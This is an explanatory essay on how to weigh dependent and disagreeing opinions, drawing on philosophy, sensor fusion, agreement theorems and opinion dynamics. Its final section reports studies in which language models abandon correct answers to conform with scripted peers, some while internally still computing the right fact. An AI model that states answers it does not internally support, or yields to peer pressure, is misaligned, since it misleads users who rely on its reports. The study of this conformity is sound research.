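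If you average the estimates, the variance (the average squared error) is the variance of a single estimate multiplied by [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] ÷ *n*. With independent errors, it would be multiplied by 1 ÷ *n*. The crowd is therefore worth this many independent people:

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

| Correlation between errors | 10 people are worth | 100 people are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
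| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

When people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the tenth person's opinion adds as much information as 0.06 of an independent opinion, and the hundredth adds less than 0.001. One person whose errors have a different source would add more.

The formula doesn't apply directly to yes-or-no votes, where the pattern of shared errors matters as well as the correlation. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.29. If they all copy the same source in 29% of cases and are independent in the rest, the majority is right 76% of the time. But if all three are right in 55% of cases and only one is right in the other 45%, with each judge equally likely to be that one, the correlation is still 0.29 and the majority is right only 55% of the time, less often than a single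 judge.

### Does a copied opinion count?

Elga and Kelly disagree about much else, but both think an opinion adds nothing if it depends entirely on one you have already considered. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, quotes Kelly's remark that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence" and defends the idea against Lackey, who rejected it in 2013.

In Barnett's first example, you can't solve a problem in a logic exam, so you look at your neighbours' papers. Beth and Chad have one answer and Anna has the opposite one. You think all three are equally good at logic, so you would normally go with Beth and Chad. But you saw Chad copy Beth, which seems to leave you with one opinion on each side.

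Lackey replies that whether Chad's agreement counts depends on how he copied Beth's answer. If he checked her working, or satisfied himself that she was reliable before he copied, his agreement gives you some extra reason to trust her answer. If he would have copied anything she wrote, his agreement gives you no extra reason, but on Lackey's account he is then too irrational to be a peer. Either way, you don't need a special principle about dependent peers.

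This works only if peers must be equally rational. If peers need only be equally likely to be right, as Elga thinks, then Chad is Beth's peer even when he copies blindly, because he is right whenever she is. Barnett also gives an example that doesn't rely on Elga's definition. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of other people judge it by how they strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn thinks one chicken is female, and everyone else thinks it is male. Although they are all rational and equally reliable, it would be a mistake to side with the millions, because their method has just given the same result millions of times.

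These people's opinions are redundant even though none of them copied another. Barnett proposes that a second person's opinion is completely dependent on a first person's if, before hearing either, you could be certain what the second would think given what the first thinks. Two opinions are completely independent if, once you know whether the claim is true, learning one doesn't change how likely the other is. Reliable people with independent opinions will still usually agree, but only because each is usually right.

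This account allows for everything in between. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six, so that her answer alone gives odds of 5 to 1. Chad's agreement can then be worth different amounts:

| How Chad reached his answer | Odds that their shared answer is right | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| He copied Beth blindly | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| He copied Beth but catches and corrects half of her mistakes | 10 to 1 | 91% |
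| He worked alone and is as reliable as Beth | 25 to 1 | 96% |

A very reliable person's opinion can also be useless to you. If Anna, Beth and Chad work independently this time, and a fourth student writes down their most popular answer, she may well be the most reliable of the four. But her answer gives you no new evidence if you have already seen theirs.

Barnett and Lackey agree about most versions of the exam, because the checking that Lackey thinks gives Chad's opinion some weight usually also keeps it from being completely dependent in Barnett's sense. The chicken example is a more decisive test, and Barnett's verdict about it is hard to reject. His account also makes dependence relative to what you know. You need some idea of how a hundred dissenters reached their opinions before you can tell how much weight those opinions deserve.

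### Building dependence into a Bayesian rule

Mulligan (2019), in *The Epistemology of Disagreement: Why Not Bayesianism?*, thinks philosophers are wrong to choose a conciliatory or steadfast rule based on a few intuitive cases. He argues for a thoroughly Bayesian approach, which recommends conciliating in some cases and standing firm in others. It applies to groups of any size, people who are better or worse judges than you, and people whose opinions depend on one another.

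Mulligan calls his approach "modelling" and contrasts it with a "functional" one. Roughly, a functional approach puts everyone's credences into a fixed formula, such as an average, while a modelling approach conditionalises on what people report. The exam table is a small example of modelling. Chad gives the same answer in every row, but the rows differ in how likely he would have been to agree with Beth if she were wrong.

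Mulligan (2026), in *The Rational Response to Excessive Confidence*, applies a Bayesian form of conciliationism to people who are certain, or almost certain, that they are right. He argues that existing conciliatory rules give the wrong results in these cases. If you multiply your odds by those of someone with a credence of 1, for instance, you become certain too, however many people disagree. But if you know that people who claim certainty about such questions are right 90% of the time, you should multiply your odds by only 9. Modelling people this way requires information about their reliability.

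### How people use advice

Psychologists have measured how much people revise their answers when someone disagrees. In a typical experiment, you estimate the year of a historical event, see someone else's estimate and then give a final answer. If you first say 1850, your adviser says 1890 and you settle on 1862, you have moved 12 of the 40 years, so your weight on the advice is 0.3. The average weight in such experiments is often about 0.3, although counting both estimates equally would make it 0.5.

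*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that people gave more weight to their own opinions than to their advisers'. More knowledgeable people discounted advice more heavily, and everyone gave less weight to advice further from their first estimate. Using the advice improved their accuracy, but by less than it could have.

Giving advice an average weight of 0.3 isn't necessarily much less accurate than giving it equal weight. Suppose you and your adviser are equally accurate and your errors are independent. If you always move 30% of the way toward your adviser's estimate, your typical error (the square root of the variance) falls by 24%, compared with 29% if you always move halfway. But your average weight is also 0.3 if you ignore the advice 70% of the time and adopt it completely the other 30%. In that case, if you have no idea which estimate is better, your typical error doesn't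 fall at all.

Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, found that people tend to choose one estimate when they should combine the two. Most of their participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged. Choosing is better only if one person is much more accurate, you can tell who it is, or the two people make much the same errors. If their errors are independent, averaging is more accurate than always choosing the better judge, unless the other's typical error is more than 1.7 times as large. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 1.3 times.

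These results count against the excuse that people who stand firm are usually responding to good private reasons. If they were, they would have lost less accuracy by not averaging. The results don't refute steadfast views, which are about what people ought to do.

Researchers have begun to study the same behaviour when the adviser is an AI system. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) distinguishes a "belief switch", in which someone abandons their original position, from a "belief shift", in which they become more or less sure of it. The distinction matters for peer disagreement because a study that counted only switches would record no effect when someone dropped from 90% to 60% confident after an AI system contradicted them, even though that is a substantial revision.

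*Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, an article from the French business school IÉSEG, describes three experiments on how people respond to AI recommendations. When events matched people's expectations, they tended to dismiss contradictory suggestions, often assuming that the AI was malfunctioning. When something unexpected happened, they stopped trying to solve the original problem on their own. Assuming a malfunction just because a system disagrees with you violates the independence principle. The assumption would be more reasonable if you already knew that the system often failed in such situations.

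### Robots that hear their own data

Engineers can calculate exactly how dependence affects the estimates of robots and sensor networks. Suppose robot A measures the distance to a box as 10 metres and robot B measures it as 13 metres. Each reading has a typical error of 2 metres, and the errors are independent. A sends its reading to B, which averages the two and gets 11.5 metres. The typical error of this average is 1.41 metres, because averaging two independent readings divides the error by the square root of 2.

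B now sends its estimate of 11.5 metres back to A. If A's software treats this as new evidence, it combines A's own reading with an estimate worth two readings, and gets 11 metres with a calculated error of 1.15 metres. But B's estimate already includes A's reading, so the software counts that reading twice and treats two readings as three. The real typical error of A's new estimate is 1.49 metres, slightly worse than B's.

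If they continue, the robots become steadily more overconfident:

| Messages sent | Readings counted by the latest receiver | Calculated error | Real typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 m | 1.41 m |
| 2 | 3 | 1.15 m | 1.49 m |
| 3 | 5 | 0.89 m | 1.44 m |
| 4 | 8 | 0.71 m | 1.46 m |
| 6 | 21 | 0.44 m | 1.45 m |

After six messages, A's calculated error is less than a third of the real one, although neither robot has looked at the box again. With many robots, the data can also return to its source through other robots, so it doesn't help much if each robot merely avoids replying to the one it has just heard from.

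### Three remedies

The most direct remedy is for the robots to send each other labeled raw observations, so that each robot can count every observation only once. This gives the best possible estimate, but it takes a lot of bandwidth and memory because every robot must store and pass on every observation that any of them has made.

Robots can save bandwidth by sending their estimates with a record of where the data came from. When A receives B's estimate, A can subtract its own contribution before combining the two. In the example, A would add its one reading to B's two, subtract the one they share and correctly get two. This is the same correction as dividing by the odds that shared evidence supports. The correction is easy with two robots, but in a large network with many loops, it can be very hard to work out what two estimates share.

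Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced a third method, covariance intersection, in 1997 for cases where nobody knows how much two estimates share. Each estimate *x* comes with a covariance matrix *P*, a table that records the size of its errors in each direction and how they are related. The combined estimate *x* and its matrix *P* are:

*P*⁻¹ = ω*P*ₐ⁻¹ + (1 − ω)*P*ᵦ⁻¹

*x* = *P*[ω*P*ₐ⁻¹*x*ₐ + (1 − ω)*P*ᵦ⁻¹*x*ᵦ]

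The inverse of a covariance matrix measures how much information an estimate contains. If the errors were independent, you would add the two inverses. Covariance intersection instead takes their weighted average, with a weight ω between 0 and 1 chosen to minimize the combined error. For estimates with normally distributed errors, this is weighted geometric pooling, and adding the inverses is equivalent to upco.

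Covariance intersection guarantees that if neither robot understates its own error, the combined estimate won't understate its error either, however strongly their errors are correlated. When A receives B's estimate of 11.5 metres, the method puts all the weight on that estimate because it is more accurate. A ends up with 11.5 metres and an error of 1.41 metres, which is exactly right, and further messages don't change either number.

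In two dimensions, covariance intersection can do more than pick the better estimate. Suppose A knows an object's east–west position with a variance of 1 and its north–south position with a variance of 9, while B's figures are the other way round. With equal weights, the combined variance is 1.8 in each direction. If the errors were independent, the correct figure would be 0.9, so keeping the method's guarantee doubles the stated variance. The same doubling occurs in one dimension when two independent readings have the same variance, because the method treats them as a single reading.

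### Choosing which vehicles to trust

Another approach is to rely on a few good sources and ignore the rest. *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosophical term "peer disagreement" for any case in which two systems give different true-or-false answers to the same question. These "peers" needn't be equals, and the method depends on ranking them. One vehicle counts as more expert than another if it is at least as good on every measured quality and better on at least one.

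In their example, five vehicles at a crossroads must decide whether a pedestrian crossing is clear. The researchers rank them by how much of the crossing their cameras cover and how large the pedestrian appears in the image. The three best-placed vehicles detect a pedestrian, and the other two don't. Under the "two-expert" rule, a vehicle changes its answer only if the two experts ranked above it both disagree. The rule corrects both mistaken vehicles, but a simple majority vote would have done the same.

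The researchers then simulated 20 systems in 100 configurations and compared several rules. Before the systems shared anything, 52.7% of their answers were wrong. The researchers report that the two-expert rule corrected 50.8% of errors and introduced 2%, while majority voting corrected 8% and introduced 50%. These can't all be percentages of all answers, since only 47.3% were right at the start, but the difference between the rules is clear.

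Much of that difference comes from the set-up. By Condorcet's theorem, when voters are usually wrong, a majority of them is even more likely to be wrong than a single voter, so majority voting was bound to do badly. The researchers also assumed that systems with better attributes make fewer errors. In another simulation, where no system was wrong more than 22% of the time, majority voting did better than the two-expert rule. When every system was wrong at least 80% of the time, no rule helped.

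Saidi and colleagues prefer two experts to one because it is less likely that both are wrong. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. But two vehicles with identical cameras, facing the same glare, may share errors. If each were still wrong 10% of the time but their errors had a correlation of 0.3, both would be wrong 3.7% of the time.

The rule also makes the vehicles' answers depend on one another. Once two successive vehicles in the ranking agree, every vehicle below them adopts their answer. This makes the calculation fast, but 20 unanimous vehicles may then reflect the observations of only two. Another vehicle that counted their answers as 20 independent observations would make the same mistake as robot A.

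### Faulty sensors

None of these methods works well if a faulty sensor reports a wrong answer with a very small error estimate. Covariance intersection would give that sensor most of the weight, and the method's guarantee holds only if each source reports its own accuracy correctly. A ranking by camera coverage would likewise favour a well-placed vehicle even if its camera were broken.

One simple defence is to use the median. If five sensors report 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.3 and 55 metres, the mean is 19.1 but the median is 10.1. The median stays within the range of the working sensors as long as fewer than half are faulty, but it gives no protection if most of them share a fault.

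Agreement is harder to reach when a faulty computer can send different messages to different recipients. Suppose computer A sends "brake" to B and "continue" to C. B reports to C that it received "brake". C can't determine whether A sent conflicting messages or B passed on the wrong one. With a fourth computer, C has a third report of what A sent and can go with the majority. Leslie Lamport and his colleagues proved that at least 3*m* + 1 computers are needed to reach agreement when *m* of them may fail in this way, unless messages carry signatures that can't be forged.

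Agreement in this sense doesn't guarantee truth, since working computers can agree on a mistaken reading. Saidi and colleagues suggest that relying on experts may help even when more than a third of the systems are wrong. But they haven't proved this, and they tested random errors rather than components that send conflicting messages.

Engineers also often program a robot to reject any reading too far from its current estimate, for example by more than three times the expected error. This is risky if the robot has counted its own data many times. After six messages, robot A's estimate is 11.1 metres. Suppose a new and better sensor, with a typical error of 0.5 metres, gives a reading of 13.5. The difference is only about 1.5 times what you would expect given A's real error, so A should use the new reading. But the error A has calculated is too small, which makes the difference more than 3.5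 times the expected size, so A rejects the best evidence available as a fault.

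## What happens when a group keeps exchanging opinions

Robots A and B became overconfident because each treated the other's reply as new evidence. A perfect reasoner would instead work out what the other must have observed to give that reply. If two people reason like this and start from the same prior (their credences before either learned anything), they can't openly disagree forever.

### Aumann's theorem

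Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on.

Everyone can know a fact without it being common knowledge. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, explains the difference with a puzzle about two children with muddy foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own, so both already know that at least one forehead is muddy. Their teacher announces this fact and asks whether they know that their own forehead is muddy. Neither does. When the teacher asks again, both do, because each can reason that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have known the answer the first time. The announcement made a difference because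 it turned something they both knew into common knowledge.

The proof of the theorem is short. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice is 70% confident of a claim and Bob is 40% confident. Take all the possibilities that their common knowledge leaves open. Alice's private information divides these into groups, and she would be 70% confident whichever group she was in. The claim must therefore have a probability of 70% over all the possibilities together. By the same reasoning about Bob, it must have a probability of 40%. The claim can't have both probabilities, because Alice and Bob share a prior.

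### Taking turns

Two people who disagree can reach this state by announcing their credences in turn. Suppose a machine draws a number from 1 to 9, with each equally likely. Priya learns which of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 contains the number. Leo learns whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or exactly 9. Each knows what the other's groups are, and both want to know whether the number is in the group 3–4. The number is actually 1.

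| Speaker | Numbers the speaker thinks possible | Credence announced | What the listener can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, or she would have said 0 |
| Leo | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 | 5 and 6, or he would have said 0 |
| Priya | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 4, or she would have said 1 |
| Leo | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | Nothing more |

Priya gives the same answer twice. Leo works out from the repetition that the ball isn't a 4, so he moves all the way to 1/3 instead of compromising.

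Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two people who keep exchanging credences and updating on them will eventually agree if they share a prior and there are finitely many things each might have learned. They also showed that, for any number of steps, there is an example in which both people repeat the same conflicting credences until the last step, when they agree.

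Decades later, the same two economists proved in *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis 2023) that any finite exchange of credences could be the start of a conversation between two perfect reasoners, provided that once either announces a credence of 0 or 1, both stick to it. For example, one person could repeatedly say 3/4 while the other says 1/4, before they both settle on 3/4. You therefore can't tell from a single transcript that the people in it are irrational.

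A large collection of transcripts would be more revealing. In an example from Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement*, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him she puts it at 90%. If they are perfect reasoners with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next figure to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, but she shouldn't be able to predict whether it will be above or below hers. In real arguments, we can nearly always predict that the other person will stay on their own side.

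### How many messages it takes

Aaronson found that reaching agreement needn't take too long, though he had at first suspected that this was why people fail to agree. Two people with a common prior need at most on the order of 1/(δε²) messages for their opinions to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. This limit doesn't depend on how much either of them knows.

To see why, we can measure the accuracy of a credence by its squared error, which is never more than 1. Suppose that after Bob hears Alice's credence and updates his own, there is still a probability of at least δ that the two credences differ by more than ε. Bob has all the information Alice's announcement conveyed as well as his own, so his expected squared error must be at least δε² lower than hers. The error can't fall below zero, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

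Two people who want their estimates to be within 0.1 of each other with 90% probability may need up to 1,000 messages. Many conversations will need far fewer, but a guarantee that allows for so many is of little use in practice. Each message also requires difficult calculations. Aaronson describes a way for agents with limited computing power to imitate perfect reasoners, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). With ε (the margin) and δ (the chance of missing it) both at 0.1, the exponent is on the order of a billion.

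### Why the theorem doesn't settle the dispute about peers

Aumann's theorem concerns people who have different evidence, so it doesn't prove conciliationism. You and your friend in the restaurant saw the same bill. If you had both been perfect reasoners with a common prior, you would have had the same credence before either of you spoke. Since you didn't, either someone made a mistake or you started from different priors, and the theorem assumes that neither happens.

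Some philosophers have used Aumann's theorem to argue against uniqueness, the claim that a body of evidence supports only one rational attitude. Jurors and scientists often know one another's opinions and still disagree, apparently without being irrational. If uniqueness required all rational people to share a prior, the theorem would seem to rule this out. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, replies that Aumann's proof relies on further assumptions, including that the two people commonly know both which prior they share and that each of them conditionalises.

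The first of these matters because Leo could learn from Priya's "1/3" only if he knew what she would have said had the ball been a 4. If he had thought she might have started with peculiar opinions that would lead her to say 1/3 whatever she saw, he would have learned nothing, even if her opinions were in fact the same as his. Lederman constructs models in which people share a prior, have common knowledge of each other's credences and still disagree. This is a good defence of uniqueness, though it doesn't show that uniqueness is true.

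Aaronson concludes instead that if long conversations aren't the obstacle to agreement, we should ask why people's priors differ. Following the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, he asks what grounds you could have for favouring your own prior if different genes would have given you the opposite opinion. This is a reason for modesty, but it rests on an argument about the origin of priors, not on the theorem. A permissivist could reply, as before, that nobody can assess a prior without using one.

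### Agreeing on less than you know together

Even perfect reasoners can agree on a less accurate probability than they would have reached by sharing their evidence. An online review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* illustrates this with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in secret and want to know whether they rolled the same number. Whatever they rolled, each assigns a probability of 1/6 to a match, so they agree from the start and can learn nothing by exchanging probabilities. If they told each other their rolls, they would know the answer.

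Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. If the dice are very slightly uneven, so that each number has a different probability between 16.4% and 17.0%, a player's credence reveals exactly what they rolled. But this helps only someone who can tell 16.8% from 17.0% and who trusts that the speaker is being that precise. People who round to the nearest 5% would still remain at about 1/6, so the problem is probably common in practice.

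### Agreement without perfect reasoning

Computer scientists have shown that much of this still holds without perfect reasoners or a common prior. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, imagine a doctor and a predictive model who assess a new patient every day. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor can observe things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The two take turns giving a probability until their estimates are close enough.

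The main requirement is "conversation calibration". The model meets it if the disease turns up in 60% of the patients for whom the doctor said 40% and the model then gave 60%, and likewise for every other pair of figures. The doctor has to meet the same condition when replying to the model. This is much easier than perfect reasoning, because each has to take account only of their own figure and the last one they received.

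If both are calibrated in this way, over a long enough period they agree to within ε after at most 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. This matches Aaronson's limit. Their final predictions are also more accurate than either's first ones. If they exchange recommended treatments instead of probabilities, the limit falls to 1/(δε), which is 100 rounds instead of 1,000 for the figures above. The researchers can convert any predictive model into one that meets the calibration condition, but there is no equivalent method for doctors.

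*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) identifies a condition under which the conversation also combines what the two parties know. Whenever some way of predicting from both parties' data would beat a constant guess, one party must be able to beat a constant guess, perhaps only slightly, from their own data alone. The dice don't meet this condition because neither roll is useful by itself. Two medical tests whose results each raise or lower the estimated risk of a disease normally would. The paper's result implies that perfect reasoners with a common prior always end up at least as accurate as the best linear formula applied to both sets of data.

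*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) relaxes the condition further. It describes a procedure in which agents tell each other only which action they expect to be best, and proves that it works under strictly weaker assumptions. However, the guarantee gets exponentially weaker as the problem requires more communication.

### Language models that exchange probabilities

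*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to language models that each hold part of the information needed for a task. It proves that exchanging probabilities can be better than exchanging recommendations.

A version of their example uses three coins. Alice sees the first and third, and Bob sees the second. The probability of some claim starts at 50%. It rises by 20 points if the first coin is heads and falls by 20 if it is tails. It then rises by 15 points if there is an even number of tails among the first two coins and falls by 15 if the number is odd. Finally, it rises or falls by 10 points in the same way for all three coins. Suppose the coins land heads, tails, heads:

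| Speaker | Exchanging probabilities | Exchanging recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 70% | Bet on the claim |
| Bob | 55% | Bet on the claim |
| Alice | 45% | Bet on the claim |

If they exchange probabilities, Alice can tell from Bob's 55% that his coin landed tails, and she correctly decides to bet against the claim. If they exchange recommendations, Bob would say the same thing whichever way his coin landed, so Alice learns nothing from him, and they make the wrong bet a quarter of the time.

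The researchers then tested four OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4-mini, by giving pairs of agents different halves of the map of a small maze. For three of the models, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging moves, and for the fourth it worked only slightly better. The stated probabilities were poorly calibrated. When the researchers corrected them using results from other mazes, average success after four rounds at least doubled for every model.

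It is less clear whether the correction helped the models learn from each other. The mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced every preference for up or left with an even split between down and right did about as well as the full correction. For GPT-5, the full correction did slightly better than the crude rule, which is weak evidence that its probabilities carried information beyond what the crude rule used. When agents sent each other full written responses, including their reasoning, the two models tested almost never succeeded, although GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map.

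### Repeated averaging

Most people don't work out what others must have seen. In a much simpler model, largely due to the statistician Morris DeGroot, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them. If *p*(*t*) is the list of everyone's opinions at time *t*, and *T* is a table of the weight each person gives to each other person, then *p*(*t*) = *Tp*(*t* − 1).

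Suppose Rosa gives 80% of the weight to her own opinion and 10% each to Sam's and Tess's. Sam and Tess each give half the weight to their own opinion and half to Rosa's.

| Round | Rosa | Sam | Tess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Eventually | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The simple average of their first opinions is 0.5, but they settle on 0.73 because Rosa's first opinion has five times as much influence as Sam's or Tess's. If Rosa had ignored the others completely, all three would have ended at 0.90.

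Averaging opinions is very different from Aumann's process. If Priya and Leo had averaged their first credences of 1/3 and 1/2, they would have agreed on 5/12, although their information supports 1/3. Averaging also counts the same opinion twice, because Sam's opinion comes back to him through Rosa and he treats it as hers.

Large groups can nevertheless do well with this rule. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2007) assume that everyone starts with an independent estimate that is right on average. They prove that the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero. How quickly the group reaches a consensus does not affect whether it is accurate.

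One celebrity can be enough to prevent this. Suppose 999 people each give half the weight to their own estimate and half to a celebrity's, while the celebrity gives equal weight to all 1,000 estimates. The celebrity's first estimate will then make up a third of the consensus, even though the celebrity listens to everybody. If everyone's first estimate was equally accurate, the consensus will be only as accurate as the average of nine independent estimates.

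### Heeding only similar opinions

If the members of a group repeatedly average their opinions, and everyone hears from everyone else, at least indirectly, they almost always reach a consensus. Real groups often don't. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, investigate when a group ends in consensus, in two opposed camps or in many fragments. In their best-known model, each member averages their opinion only with those close enough to it.

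Suppose four people have credences of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, and in each round everyone adopts the average of their own credence and those close to it. If they count only credences within 0.2 of their own, they split into two camps after one round, at 0.25 and 0.65, and stay there. If they count those within 0.35, all four agree on 0.45 after three rounds.

This is a simplified picture of what could happen if people followed Elga's suggestion about Ann and Beth and counted as peers mainly those who shared their outlook. Members of each camp would conciliate fully with one another. But the model contains no evidence about the disputed question, so both the camps and the consensus could be far from the truth.

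In *Simulating Peer Disagreements* (2010), the philosopher Igor Douven used an extended version of the model, in which people also keep receiving data about the question. He compared groups that averaged their opinions with groups whose members kept to their own opinions and data. When the data were noisy, averaging brought people closer to the truth in the end, though more slowly, but it had no such advantage when the data were precise. Douven concluded that whether to split the difference with a peer depends on the circumstances.

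Some arithmetic shows how both results are possible. Suppose ten people each make a new measurement every round, with a typical error of 10 units, and give it a weight of 10%. Their typical error settles at 2.3 units if they give the other 90% to their own previous estimate, and at 1.2 units if they give it to the group's previous average. Now suppose the measurements are exact and the weights are the same. Someone who starts 2 units from the truth, in a group whose average starts 20 units off, will be 0.7 units off after ten rounds alone and 7 units off after ten rounds of averaging.

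Douven's result counts against a rule that peers should always split the difference, but less against conciliationism in general. If you know that your measurements are exact, you should give them far more than 10% of the weight, and so should everyone else.

### Sharing results instead of opinions

Scientists usually exchange results as well as opinions, and what they believe affects which experiments they do next. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Researchers choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses whichever they think is better, sees their contacts' results, and updates their beliefs using Bayes' rule. Zollman found that groups in which everyone saw all the results learned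 faster than groups with fewer connections, but settled on the worse treatment more often.

A small example shows why. The old treatment works half the time, and the new one works either 60% or 40% of the time. The new one is in fact better, and three researchers each start out 55% confident of this. Each treats one patient per round and gives up on the new treatment if their credence drops below 50%, which happens as soon as its failures outnumber its successes.

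| | Share every result | Work alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given researcher eventually gives up | 54% | 67% |
| Chance that all three eventually give up | 54% | 30% |

When three researchers testing a new treatment share their results, each can judge it more reliably than from one result alone. But if those results happen to make the treatment look worse than it is, all three are discouraged at once, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If they work alone, it is more likely that one of them will keep testing the treatment and can convince the others later.

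In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed that this benefit appears only when there are few researchers, small experiments and little difference between the treatments. Otherwise, fully connected groups are about as reliable and learn faster. Likewise, if each researcher in the example treats 25 patients per round instead of one, the chance that all three give up is about 4% when they share results and less than 1% when they work alone. The model is therefore a poor reason to restrict communication among scientists in general.

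### Does the group need stubborn people?

Zollman suggested in a later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), that stubbornness could have the same benefit as limited communication. If some researchers start with extreme opinions, a few bad results won't change their minds, so the group tests both options for longer. But if the researchers are both stubborn and poorly connected, they may never agree on the better option.

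Whether a stubborn person helps depends on what others learn from them. Golub and Jackson point out that in Bala and Goyal's model, someone who persists with an action reveals how well it works, and if it works best, their neighbours will copy it. In DeGroot's model, a stubborn person adds no new information after their first estimate, but pulls everyone else towards it.

This supports the steadfast view less than it may seem to, because the group benefits from someone continuing to test the new treatment, whether or not that person remains confident in it. Suppose that after a failure, one of the three researchers becomes only 45% confident that the new treatment is better. She would then expect it to work 49% of the time, compared with 50% for the old one. If she keeps using it, she should expect to cure one fewer patient in every 100, but she might discover that it cures one more in every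 ten. She can think this worthwhile and still agree with her colleagues that the new treatment is probably worse.

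## How language-model agents respond when peers contradict them

In DeGroot's model, the weight people give to one another's opinions is an assumption. Researchers can measure the weight a language model gives to others' opinions by contradicting it thousands of times and recording when its answer changes. Most of these experiments adapt one that Solomon Asch ran on people in the 1950s.

### Asch's experiment with scripted peers

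Asch showed people a line and asked which of three others matched its length. This was easy, but each subject answered after several others, who were secretly working for Asch and usually all gave the same wrong answer. Subjects repeated the wrong answer about 32% of the time. When just one of the others gave the right answer, the figure fell to about 5.5%. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) quote both figures in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, their study of the same behaviour in language models.

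In the usual adaptation of Asch's experiment, a model first answers a question alone. The researchers then show it text in which several peers give a different answer, and ask again. They usually write the peers' answers themselves instead of using other models. An early benchmark of this kind, Weng, Chen and Wang's *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), examined the effects of majority size and interaction length. Alessandro Bellina and colleagues stayed closer to Asch by using a simple visual test. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that models that did very well when tested alone began confidently giving wrong answers under peer pressure.

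A model can have good reason to switch to its peers' answer. Suppose you and three others independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each of you is right 80% of the time. If all three contradict you, the odds are 16 to 1 that you are wrong, so you should switch. But these experiments usually include only questions that the model first answered correctly, and then show it wrong answers from peers, so a model that followed this sensible policy would switch every time and get the worst possible score.

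How often a model gives in to its peers is less informative than what makes that rate rise or fall. A model that revised its answers for good reasons would respond to how reliable its peers were, what arguments they gave and whether they had reached their answers independently.

### What a model still computes after giving in

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) investigated whether a model that gives in to its peers changes anything besides its stated answer. Its questions take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer Madrid, the model must first identify the country as Spain, which the transcript never mentions. After the model answers correctly, three scripted peers all give the answer to a different question, such as Rome, and the model answers again.

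The researchers tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. These gave in on 8%, 25%, 39% and 90% of the questions. To see whether a model that had given in was still working out the original fact, Ni and Zou examined its internal activity. A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. A technique called the Jacobian lens estimates which words the numbers in a given layer dispose the model to produce. Ni and Zou checked how often the original fact ranked among the top 100 words, out of a vocabulary of more than 128,000, just as the model began its second answer. They then subtracted the same figure for an unrelated fact, which leaves a score for the trace of the original fact:

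| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Trace, first answer visible | Trace, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

A trace of 0.85 means the original fact's rate of appearing in the top 100 was 85 percentage points higher than the unrelated fact's. So three of the models often still computed the premise of the right answer while giving the wrong one. Llama barely did so when its first answer was visible.

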